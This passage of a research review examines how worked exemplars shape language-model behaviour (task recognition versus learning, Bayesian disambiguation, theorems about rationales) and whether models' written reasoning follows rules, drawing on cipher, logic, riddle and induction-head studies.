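- **Abstract labels** replace words like "positive" with arbitrary numbers, in a prompt that doesn't describe the task. The numbers change meaning from one prompt to the next, so the model has to learn the link from the exemplars.

With random labels, even small models scored above chance. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. But accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or saw more examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, while large models improved steadily as they saw more. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but still did better with correct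 labels.

Pan and colleagues conclude that models of every size are capable of task recognition, but only large models are capable of task learning. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. A model that links 0 to negative reviews and 1 to positive ones may have recognised a familiar task and learned only new names for the answers. With abstract labels, models also improved more slowly on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

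The results with abstract labels give more support to the idea that enough exemplars can override training, since large models adopted a new rule as the evidence for it grew. However, an arbitrary number used as a label hardly contradicts anything the models learned in training, so the exemplars added to that training more than they overrode it.

Random labels do contradict training, and the flat curve is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule in this case. Suppose that in ordinary text about reviews, the label is right 95% of the time. Each right label then multiplies the odds of the ordinary task over random labelling by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each wrong label multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. One right and one wrong label together multiply the odds by 0.19, a factor of 5.3 in favour of random labelling. With two possible labels, 32 randomly labelled examples contain about 16 such pairs,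 which together favour random labelling by more than 300 billion to one.

A learner that followed Bayes' rule would be guessing by then, unless it had initially considered random labels almost impossible. The models kept classifying, so they seem to have identified the task mostly from the inputs and layout and given the labels much less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

Other evidence on whether models update in a Bayesian way is conflicting. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, closely mimicked a Bayesian predictor. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes later work that reached the opposite conclusion for large language models, because they violated the martingale property. This property means that if the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner should not expect its prediction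 to drift in any particular direction as more data arrives. If it did, it should have changed its prediction already. A violation counts against the simple formula in which every exemplar multiplies the odds, but less clearly against the full model of Xie and colleagues, in which neighbouring exemplars affect each other and their order can matter.

Training can also change the balance between recognition and learning. Pan and colleagues mention work from the same period in which instruction training strengthened a model's existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones. In Bayesian terms, such training raises the prior probability of familiar tasks. That would help explain why invalid exemplars made little difference to Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on written rationales. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*,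 found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that models with more of this competition used exemplars less effectively.

### What the theorems about rationales prove

Xie and colleagues' exemplars have a short input and a one-word output. *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to rationales by giving it two hidden levels. A "context" sets the general kind of reasoning, such as arithmetic, for the whole text. Within it, each step has its own "intention", which depends on earlier steps. In Leah's problem, one intention is to add the two amounts and the next is to subtract what the sisters ate.

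The theorem depends on how ambiguous the exemplars are. The ambiguity of an exemplar, written $\epsilon(Z)$, is the probability, after reading it, that its true context and intentions were not the ones behind it. Let $p_N$ be the probability that the model gives to some rationale after $N$ exemplars, and $p^*$ the probability it would have if the context were known. Then

$$\left| p_N - p^* \right| \;\le\; 2\,\frac{\epsilon(q)}{1-\epsilon(q)} \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\epsilon(Z_k)}{1-\epsilon(Z_k)}$$

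where $q$ is the new question and $Z_k$ is the $k$-th exemplar. If the question has an ambiguity of 0.5 and each exemplar 0.2, the question contributes a factor of 2 and each exemplar a factor of 0.25. Four exemplars reduce the limit on the error to 0.008. An exemplar with an ambiguity of 0.5 or more doesn't reduce it at all. Tutunov and colleagues suggest splitting such a rationale into finer steps, on the assumption that a longer chain of steps leaves less doubt about the context.

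This version of the theorem requires every context to be equally common in the training text. When their frequencies differ, the factor for each exemplar is multiplied by $\gamma$, the ratio of the true context's frequency to that of the rarest alternative. If $\gamma$ is 3, the factor in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the limit after four exemplars is 0.63, which is nearly useless. If $\gamma$ is 5, the factor is 1.25 and the limit grows with every exemplar.

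A common context makes the guarantee weaker because a reader will guess such a context from almost any text, so low ambiguity doesn't show that the exemplar itself carried much evidence.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, make unequal priors central. They let $c$ be the largest ratio between the priors of any two tasks, and define a measure $\varepsilon$ that is small when the question and the exemplars are clear. The part of the error due to ambiguity then shrinks exponentially with the number of exemplars if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/c$. If one task is 100 times as common as another, for instance, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.01. (The exact condition is stricter, because earlier exemplars can still influence the text after a separator.)

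Jiao and colleagues argue that some earlier theory wrongly implied that exemplars always reduce ambiguity, because it ignored unequal priors. Their threshold allows for exemplars that may not help. But the theorem doesn't prove that exemplars above the threshold do harm, since it gives only an upper limit on the error.

They also claim that rationales prompt the model to break a task into parts, which question-and-answer exemplars can't do. In one of their examples, Bob has 4 boxes of 5 chocolates and gives 2 away, so the model has to multiply, subtract and state the answer. A model may have learned to do each step in training without ever seeing them in this order, and the rationale shows the order.

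Suppose any two sequences compatible with the prompt differ in at least $K$ steps. A wrong sequence then conflicts with each exemplar in $K$ places, so the exponent in the error term is the number of exemplars times $K$. If the basic factor is 0.5, four question-and-answer exemplars reduce the term to 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. Four exemplars with rationales and $K = 3$ reduce it to 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0002.

### What the theorems leave out

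Both theorems assume that the exemplars correctly demonstrate the task the user has in mind, so neither covers invalid exemplars. Jiao and colleagues also assume that all the exemplars follow the same sequence of steps, but the eight that Wei and colleagues wrote don't. Leah's problem needs an addition and a subtraction, while Olivia's bagels need a multiplication and a subtraction. One could define the steps more loosely, as "combine some amounts", but then identifying the sequence would no longer determine which operation the model should use.

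If we still apply the same reasoning to invalid exemplars, it predicts that the model will copy their steps. If every exemplar subtracted, then added, then subtracted 6, the exemplars would identify that sequence just as surely as valid ones identify a valid sequence, and the model should follow it.

The guarantees are also much weaker for real models than the exponential terms suggest. Tutunov and colleagues assume that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly. Jiao and colleagues drop that assumption, but their proof uses a one-layer network whose width grows with the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of only ten tokens, the width is on the order of 10⁵¹. Their limit for rationales also contains a term for how far the reasoning tasks differ from those in training, which extra exemplars don't shrink. The proof multiplies this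 term by at least the inverse of the whole prompt's probability. For a prompt of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the multiplier is at least 10¹⁰⁰. Unless the mismatch is almost exactly zero, the theorem doesn't limit the error.

The theorems show that clear exemplars can in principle settle which task is meant, and that rationales can help. They don't establish how much of the measured gain comes from identifying the task. Tutunov and colleagues left experiments for later work.

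An older experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that clarifying the task is not enough. Their exemplars with the rationale after the answer contained the same information about how to solve the problem as those with the rationale first, but did no better than standard prompting. This seems to count against the view of Jiao and colleagues, who think a rationale mainly clarifies which path the reasoning should take and criticise the rival explanation that written steps give the model more room to compute. A defender of disambiguation can fairly reply that the answer-first exemplars pointed to a different task, "answer first and explain afterwards", but must then accept that knowing which steps to take did little good until the model wrote them down before answering.

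### Whether a model that predicts well has found the rule

If exemplars settle the task, a model that answers new questions well should have identified the task. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether models could state the rule behind their exemplars. Each exemplar was an item with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a label for whether an action helps or hurts. A hidden rule determined the label. For example, an action might help only if the first attribute was at least medium and the fifth was at most medium. Other rules required just one of several conditions to hold, or a minimum number of them. At least four of the attributes had no effect on the label.

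The researchers created 48 rules and tested four open, instruction-trained models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all older than today's leading systems. They gave the models 100 or 200 labelled items for each rule. In one condition, a model predicted the labels of new items. In another, it wrote down the rule, and the researchers applied that rule to new items.

Direct predictions were right 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the type of rule. The rules the models wrote down were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. No model listed exactly the right attributes. On average, the models named about seven, which was nearly all the attributes.

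Liu and colleagues ruled out ambiguous exemplars and an inability to follow rules as explanations. When they searched every rule of the permitted type, only one fitted the data for 47 of the 48 rules with 100 items, and for all 48 with 200. Every model also did better when given the correct rule than when using the rule it had written. Asking the models to reason step by step before stating the rule did not reliably help.

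In another test, the prompt included the relevant attributes and their correct values along with the labelled items. For rules that needed only one condition to hold, the models then stated the correct rule 81% to 100% of the time. When the researchers added one wrong value for each attribute, this fell to between 0% and 38%. The labelled items contradicted the wrong values, so the models probably copied the values they were given without checking them against the items.

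These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the disambiguation account. The 100 labelled examples were enough to determine the right answer for 99.9% of the new items, so a Bayesian learner that considered only rules of the right type would have made almost no mistakes. The models made many mistakes, though they may have been considering a much wider range of rules, since the prompt for direct predictions didn't describe the type. Even so, the examples improved the models' predictions without narrowing the possibilities to one task.

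A model could still use a rule that it can't put into words. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to predict labels and to state rules. It then stated 97% of new rules correctly and got 98% of its predictions right. When they trained it only to state rules, it stated them almost as well, but its predictions fell to chance. Predicting from a rule and stating it are therefore separate skills, and a poor statement of a rule is weak evidence about what a model has inferred.

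### Telling disambiguation from elicitation

The two accounts are equivalent when the only open question is whether the model writes out steps. In the elicitation formula, $r$ was the share of questions on which it does. If we read $r$ as the probability of the task "solve in steps", the formula is the two-task case of Xie and colleagues' model. An instruction to think step by step is then strong evidence for that task, and calling it a trigger describes the same change in $r$.

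The two explanations differ when the prompt leaves something unclear besides whether to write steps. Cheng and colleagues' finding about answer formats is a minor case of examples clarifying the task, though this clarification does not make a model better at arithmetic.

The ambiguous version of Leah's problem, in which she and her sister "ate 15", would make a better test. Every prompt would tell the model to work in steps, so that the exemplars could not have their effect just by triggering step-by-step reasoning. Researchers would vary the number of exemplars that use the "each" reading and record how often the model adopts it.

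The elicitation account predicts no change, while the disambiguation account predicts a specific pattern of change. Suppose the model chooses the "each" reading 20% of the time with no exemplars and 50% of the time with one. That exemplar has multiplied the odds by four. If the next two are equally informative, they should raise the figure to 80% and then 94%, and an exemplar with the opposite reading should divide the odds by about four. If the question says "15 each", the exemplars should have no effect.

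## Whether the reasoning that models write follows rules

Exemplars can change which question a model answers and whether it writes out steps, but these effects don't show whether the steps follow from one another. Qwen2.5-72B did as well on school mathematics without exemplars as with them, but it could have either inferred each step or reproduced solutions from its training data. GPT-3.5 probably took part of its base-9 procedure from the prompt. If it then carried correctly in sums that the prompt didn't contain, it was applying a rule, even though the rule came from an exemplar.

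To test whether a model follows rules when it reasons, researchers need problems whose solutions it can't have memorised, and a way to check each step as well as the answer.

### Proofs about invented categories

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built such a test by generating small worlds of facts. Every question needs only one rule of logic, applied several times:

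$$\forall x\,(f(x) \rightarrow g(x)), \quad f(a) \;\;\vdash\;\; g(a)$$

If everything that is $f$ is also $g$, and $a$ is $f$, then $a$ is $g$. In a short example, the facts are that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are mammals, and that no carnivore is herbivorous. The question is whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. The proof takes two steps:

1. Fae is a cat, and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore.
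2. No carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. The statement is true.

At the second step, the model could also conclude that Fae is a mammal. That follows from the facts but doesn't help answer the question, so Saparov and He call it a misleading step. A step would be invalid if it didn't follow from the facts, for example if it relied on "every carnivore is a cat", which is not one of them.

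Most of the relevant questions replace real categories with invented words such as "wumpus", so the model can't answer from general knowledge. The sentences are also simple enough for a program to translate the model's written reasoning back into logic and check it line by line.

Saparov and He gave OpenAI models prompts containing eight examples with full proofs, and only text-davinci-002 beat chance. On five-step questions with invented words, about 93% of its steps followed directly from what came before, and about 6% were invalid. (These figures are approximate because the paper's shares for the different kinds of step add up to 101.5%.) But on the hardest version, which listed the facts in the reverse of the order needed for the proof, the model completed a correct proof only 54.5% of the time.

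The first mistake in a failed proof was usually a misleading step. In one question, Alex is a zumpus and the model had to decide whether Alex is hot. It correctly worked out that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. The given fact that dumpuses are not hot would have finished the proof, but the model instead used the fact that dumpuses are vumpuses. From there it reached numpuses, where the given facts ran out. It then made up the fact that numpuses are jompuses, circled back to zumpuses, and concluded that Alex is feisty.

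Text-davinci-002 was therefore good at taking valid steps but bad at choosing between them. Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 questions of the hardest kind, and neither was a real improvement. Sampling 40 rationales and choosing the proof with the most support gave 56% accuracy, and using exemplars that explored dead ends and then backtracked gave 55%.

A single step here may be just a search for a sentence about the current category, followed by copying the end of that sentence. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) used the same invented worlds to look for the circuits involved. This search-and-copy procedure works for any names, so it meets the definition of rule-governed inference. But the rule is very limited, since it doesn't determine which sentence to use when several fit.

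The model also didn't rely on the rule alone. It did much better with true facts about real animals than with invented words, and with true facts its accuracy did not drop when the number of steps rose from three to five. With false facts that used real words, such as "all mammals are cats", it did slightly worse than with invented words. A system that used only the rule would have scored the same in all three cases.

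These experiments date from 2022, but content still influences models newer than text-davinci-002. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), irrelevant evidence affected the models' judgements of validity. The weakness in planning is less likely to carry over to reasoning models, because they try out ideas and correct themselves.

### Ciphers that separate memory from calculation

A model can also apply a rule unreliably, or mix it with memorized content. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used shift ciphers to distinguish these possibilities. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding moves each letter back three places.

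The task is useful because three things that usually go together can vary independently:

- **The number of steps.** A shift of $n$ can be undone by moving back $n$ places or forward $26 - n$, so the shortest route is $\min(n, 26 - n)$. If a model counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips, it should do worst at 13.
- **Memory.** A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and the answers to puzzles. If a model relies on memory, it should do best at 13.
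- **The probability of the answer.** The decoded text can be a word like "mariner" or nonsense like "xcbrouw". Both take the same amount of work to decode, so only a model that favours likely text should find the first one easier.

Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers using seven-letter strings in five probability bands, with 100 strings per band at each of the 25 shifts. The prompt described the cipher and gave one worked example, which decoded "fgnl" into "stay" one letter at a time.

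GPT-4 was asked to decode shift ciphers, in which each letter is moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored zero at most shifts when the worked example in the prompt included no reasoning, and averaged 32% when it did. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25, as expected if the model counts letters in whichever direction is shorter. Accuracy also spiked at 13, which suggests memorization, since a shift of 13 is common in online text. GPT-4 decoded likely words more accurately than unlikely strings. A regression found all three effects, each very unlikely to be due to chance.

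GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the researchers rewrote the same task with numbers in place of letters, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. Listing every letter's position in the prompt raised accuracy, but it was still imperfect and still highest at 13, so the difficulty wasn't only in knowing where letters come in the alphabet.

The most revealing results come from comparing the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with the word it gave at the end. Each row of the table covers 100 strings.

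| Strings and shift | Every step correct | Final answer correct | Final answer correct despite a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely words, shift of 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Unlikely strings, shift of 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Likely words, shift of 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Unlikely strings, shift of 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 got all the steps right equally often for likely words and for nonsense. The 44-point gap in the accuracy of its final answers therefore arose when it put the letters together. If the letters spelled STAZ, it might write STAY. This helped when the right answer was a common word but hurt otherwise. For unlikely strings with a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly 21 times but still gave the wrong answer in 14 of those cases.

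GPT-4's intermediate steps were less accurate at the familiar shift of 13 than at a shift of 4, as expected if it was counting through the alphabet, but its final answers were more accurate. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 GPT-4 could also go straight from the coded text to a remembered solution.

The steps GPT-4 wrote when decoding shift ciphers look like a rule applied with errors. Moving four places forward undoes a shift of 22, but GPT-4 sometimes moved four places back. Losing track of the direction while following the procedure would explain this mistake, whereas only remembering examples would not. The steps also contributed to the answer, even though many were wrong. When the prompt made GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, it did about as badly as when it wrote no steps.

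Prabhakar and colleagues then corrupted the exemplar in two ways. In one version, the steps turned "fgnl" into the random letters w, a, b and i, but the exemplar still ended in "stay". In the other, the description specified a shift of 13 while the exemplar used 14. GPT-4 did about as well as before in both cases, although the paper gives no exact scores. This agrees with the earlier finding that invalid exemplars do little harm on familiar tasks. The description still stated the correct rule, so GPT-4 did not have to infer it from the exemplar.

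Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed trends similar to GPT-4's. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that these models combined memory with noisy reasoning. The table supports that, though memory and reasoning dominated at different points. The written letters mostly reflected the calculation, while the final answer also reflected memory and a preference for likely words.

### Small models with known training data

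Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often each cipher appeared in GPT-4's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on an artificial language made up of strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Applying F1 to APPL gives NCCY, and applying F2 to NCCY gives CCYN. The models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

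The researchers varied the test's task, length and format relative to the training data. The table gives four of the results on new tasks.

| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

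The model was 100% accurate on combinations from the training data. In the first row, it had seen F2 in each position, but never in both positions of the same problem. It applied the first F2 perfectly but almost always failed at the second. If it had learned F2 as a rule for any string, it would have succeeded. It had apparently learned whole sequences instead, and Zhao and colleagues found that it used the most similar one from its training.

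The last two rows show the opposite error, in which the answer is correct but the rationale doesn't carry out the instruction. This can happen because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Asked to apply F2 and then F1 to APPL, a model should write PPLA and then CCYN. If it wrongly followed the order from training, it would write NCCY and then CCYN.

Changes in length caused failures too. Models trained on strings of four letters produced no exact solutions for strings of three or five. They added or removed letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of operations failed on problems with a different number. Changing the format by adding, deleting or replacing a symbol in the question also reduced accuracy, especially when the change affected the string or the operations.

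Some of these failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhao and colleagues also report 0% when the test used an operation missing from the training data. But F2 is an arbitrary label, and a person who had only ever seen F1 wouldn't know what F2 meant either, so this result can't distinguish a model that reasons from one that doesn't. The fair test combines known operations in a new way, and even there the results varied. When an operation that reverses the string replaced F1, the models got 7% or 9% of the new combinations completely right.

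Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the error on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on any problem. $\Delta$ measures how far the test differs from the training data, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If the test uses only new combinations, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$. The error can never exceed $B$, so the theorem is consistent with any result from complete failure to perfect success. It would also hold for a system that had learned both rules perfectly, so any evidence that models don't reason has to come from the experiments.

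Small models trained on two operations may not behave like large ones trained on much of the internet. Zhao and colleagues partly address this objection by testing models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, which behaved similarly at every size. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their artificial data and found the same trends.

This makes model size an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out narrow training, because the two larger models still had to learn what F1 and F2 meant from a narrow set of combinations. A more informative test would explain both operations in ordinary words and then ask for a new combination, so that the model could use what it had already learned about letters and order. Prystawski and colleagues' small networks, also trained from scratch, did link variables that had never appeared together. They had learned from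 many overlapping groups of variables, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models had at most three combinations to learn from, so little in their training required them to treat the operations as separate.

Adding new combinations equal to about 0.015% of the data was enough for the models to learn the new task quickly. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that performance depends on having seen similar data. But models that could learn the task from so little new data had probably already learned most of what they needed, so their earlier scores may understate how close they were to following the rule.

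### Comparisons with people

When a model's answer depends on how a problem looks, this is often taken as evidence that the model isn't reasoning. Two studies from 2026 show how strong this evidence is by giving people the same problems.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no puzzle to solve. Nine models each answered every item ten times, and 100 people each answered three original and three altered riddles.

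| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

People often missed a riddle's trick. Models made the opposite error, and 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles came from reinterpreting a question that they should have taken literally. Asking "how is this possible?" about an ordinary visit suggests a catch, but people who read the same words usually gave the plain answer.

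Memorization seems to explain part of this. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But memorization doesn't have to cause errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet Claude's score fell 63 points on the altered versions and Gemini's fell only 10.

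We can also learn less about written reasoning from the study than its title suggests. None of the models ran in a mode that produces a long rationale, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results only cover models answering more or less at once. Fascendini and colleagues did not test whether writing out steps first would have revealed that there was no trick.

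Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that people and models make many of the same mistakes. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with a choice of two endings. In one scenario, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models tended to choose "warmer".

People were right 71% of the time overall, but their accuracy depended on details that should not have mattered. 79% of people answered correctly when the liquid on the table was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Guessing would give about 50%, so people were not guessing. They may have assumed that someone who turns on a stove near a stew means to heat it, which is sensible given how vague the story is. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same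 question again.

Gemma-4-12b, an open model from Google, had a pattern of errors similar to people's. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its performance had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. The best models resembled people less because they made fewer of these mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time.

To find out what produced the human-like answers, Studdiford and Lupyan looked at attention heads, the small units that carry out attention in a model. They replaced the activity of one head at a time with its activity on a slightly different scenario. A head was sensitive to content if changing "painting" to "mountain" had a large effect on the output, and sensitive to the abstract relation if changing "north" to "south" did. Gemma-4-12b had heads of both kinds. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced both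 its resemblance to people and its accuracy more than switching off the relation-sensitive heads did.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, and that anyone who cites the resulting errors to deny that models reason must deny that people do too. The behavioural evidence is convincing, but the experiments on attention heads provide no direct evidence about human brains, and people and models could make similar errors for different reasons.

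Applying the test to particular answers, and not to people or models as a whole, also avoids the dilemma. A person who says that the stew gets warmer isn't following the rule that unheated food cools, even if they follow it for coffee. The same is true of a model. On this view, both sometimes make rule-governed inferences, and an error on one question doesn't settle whether they followed a rule on the next.

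### Whether imitated reasoning is reasoning

The experiments don't settle whether a model's successes should be called reasoning. Shao and Cheng argue in *CoT is Not True Reasoning* that written steps constrain a model to imitate the form of reasoning. Kempt and Lavie argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that imitating the way people think aloud can itself be a way to reason.

A model might learn from its training text how to combine facts about categories. If we tell such a model that every glorp is a fend, that no fend is blue, and that Tam is a glorp, it writes that Tam is a fend and therefore not blue. If we change the second premise to say that every fend is blue, it writes that Tam is a fend and therefore blue. It also answers correctly when the questions use other invented words and longer chains of premises.

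If Shao and Cheng's claim is that such a model reproduces only the form of an argument, this case counts against it. The two rationales have the same form, but the conclusion changed because a premise did. Their claim could instead be that whatever a model learns by predicting human text is imitation, however well it works, but no possible result could count against that version. Zhao and colleagues make a narrower, more defensible claim that models have learned procedures that work only on problems similar to their training data, so their success here would not extend to less similar problems. Further tests can confirm or refute this claim.

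Kempt and Lavie's position easily covers this case, since the model imitates a procedure and reaches the right conclusions by it. Their position has trouble with rationales that look right but are not. GPT-4 wrote a list of wrong letters and then a correct word, and Zhao and colleagues' models carried out two operations in the wrong order and still gave the right answer. Both outputs looked like worked reasoning, but the written steps did not do what they were supposed to do. The steps in a simulation of reasoning must therefore also depend on the premises in the right way.

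Adding that condition settles most of the disagreement about the example of Tam. The model's steps meet the condition, so it is reasonable to call them reasoning, even though the model learned the procedure by imitation. It is harder to say how far the procedure extends, and the answer differs between models. Text-davinci-002 could take single steps with invented words but couldn't plan, and the small models trained on F1 and F2 couldn't even reuse an operation in a new pair.

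### New mathematics

Some sceptics go further and claim that models only reproduce existing solutions. Unsolved problems are the natural test, because there is no complete solution to copy. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

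If even a few of these results are both correct and new, the claim is false as it stands, because the model can't have recited a proof that no one had written. It could still have assembled the proof from known methods, but mathematicians do that too, and choosing and combining methods for a new problem is a large part of what "reasoning" usually means. Novelty is harder to establish than correctness, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether someone published the same result decades ago in an obscure journal.

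A collection of successful proofs doesn't show how reliable the model is. A system could make thousands of invalid attempts and keep only the few that pass the check. Every step of those proofs would follow the rules of logic, even if most of what the model wrote did not. To measure how often the model's steps are valid, researchers would also need the failed attempts, as Saparov and He had for their much easier proofs.

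These achievements also have little bearing on what exemplars contribute, because systems of this kind learn to produce long rationales through further training, not from a few solved examples in a prompt. The achievements are evidence that a language model can learn to infer, which weakens the general argument that such models can only imitate, but they don't show that GPT-3.5 or PaLM was inferring when it followed the eight worked examples in its prompt.

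## What studies of model internals show

A behavioural experiment examines only a model's inputs and outputs, and different computations can produce the same output. A model that writes 23 − 20 = 3 for the cafeteria problem may have done the subtraction or reproduced a line it learned in training. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also measure and change the computation that produces the 3.

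### How to find out what a component does

For each token, a model holds a long list of numbers, which at first represents only the token itself. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

The layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between tokens. When the model processes a token, each head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a mixture of their information to the current token's list, drawn mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. MLPs work on each token's list separately.

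An attention map, which plots a head's attention weights, shows where the head took information from, but not what the information was or whether any later component used it. Even if a head puts nearly all its weight on the word "chocolates", a later layer could cancel out what the head adds. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, therefore consider explanations based on such maps too shallow to support causal claims.

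To find what causes a model's output, researchers have to intervene on its internal activity. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail. *How to think step-by-step* gives the example "John and Mary went to the park. John passed the bottle to", which a model should continue with "Mary". If the prompt names Anne instead of Mary, the continuation changes to "Anne". The researchers save a component's activity from the Mary run and insert it into the Anne run. If the output changes to "Mary", that component carries information about the name.

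A knockout removes a component's contribution to test whether the model needs it. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero, but this can disrupt the rest of the network. When it did, *How to think step-by-step* instead replaced the output with its average over other prompts. This removes the component's information about the current prompt but leaves later layers with roughly the kind of input they normally get.

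### Heads that copy

The best-known copying component is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Given the text "red fox blue owl red", for example, it raises the probability of "fox" as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how the induction head works with a head in an earlier layer.

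1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds a record of the preceding word to each word's list. The list for "fox" now records that "red" came before it.
2. At the second "red", the induction head searches for a word whose record matches "red", and finds "fox".
3. The induction head copies "fox" into the current list, which makes "fox" more likely to come next.

Induction heads work on any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify them by showing a model a random sequence twice. During the repeat, they check which heads attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise its predicted probability. A model with only one layer cannot have induction heads, because they need information from an earlier layer.

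Exact matching could explain why a model repeats an exemplar's closing phrase, but not how it applies an exemplar to new material. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that these heads account for most in-context learning. They define in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which includes much that has nothing to do with worked examples.

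Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, in the same short period when most of the models' in-context learning developed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as correlational and of medium strength.

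*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) connected similar heads to the copying of false answers. The researchers gave models classification problems after exemplars with correct or incorrect labels, and decoded a prediction after each layer. In the early layers, the predictions were similar for both kinds of exemplar. After a certain layer they diverged, and the predictions made with incorrect labels got worse.

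Halawi and colleagues found heads in the later layers that attended to false labels in the exemplars and copied them. Removing a few of these "false induction heads" reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and false exemplars, with little effect on accuracy after correct ones. So the model had partly computed a better answer before these heads shifted it towards the false one. Similar heads may have led PaLM-62B to assign Chris Paul to soccer, though nobody has traced that case. Removing the heads only narrowed the accuracy gap, so they can't be its only cause.

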